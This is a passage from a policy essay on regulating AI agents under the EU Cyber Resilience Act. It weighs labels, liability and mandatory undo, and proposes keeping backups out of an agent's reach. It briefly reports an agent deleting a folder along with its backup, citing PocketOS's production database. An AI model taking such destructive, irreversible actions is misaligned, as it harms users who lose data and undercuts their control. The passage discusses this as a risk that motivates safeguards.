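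A label would be of limited use to someone like Anna, who would have to look for it and understand it before choosing an agent. It could be more useful to employers, shops and reviewers, who choose or recommend products for many people. Labels can also save a manufacturer from proving the same thing in several countries, as Britain's acceptance of foreign labels shows.

Liability gives vendors a reason to prevent harm without specifying how, so it goes out of date more slowly than a technical rule. It is also useful when a vendor follows every rule and still releases a dangerous product. But it can't recover a lost photograph, and rare claims give companies only a weak incentive to prevent harm.

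Requiring vendors to provide undo deserves more attention than it has received, because undo would protect the files that the agent is allowed to change, which are the most serious gap in isolation. The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can delete a folder may also be able to delete the folder's backup, as happened with PocketOS's production database. Backups also need disk space, which could be a problem for someone with 700 gigabytes of files. A vendor could copy only what the agent changes or deletes, and warn the user before starting a job if the copies won't fit.

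Undo can conflict with privacy. Someone may ask an agent to delete a medical letter so that nobody can read it again, and the Cyber Resilience Act itself requires manufacturers to let users permanently remove their data from a product. The vendor can meet both needs by letting the agent move files to the trash and leaving the user to empty it.

EU lawmakers could build on the existing Act to require some of this. The Commission can add agents to the Act's list of "important products", which already includes browsers, operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines. An agent isn't covered by the list just because it contains one of these. Listing agents would subject them to stricter checks against the current requirements, normally after a transition of at least 12 months, but it wouldn't require deletions to be recoverable. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to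 require that. A member state couldn't simply go further alone, because the Act prevents national governments from adding cybersecurity requirements for the sale of products it already covers.
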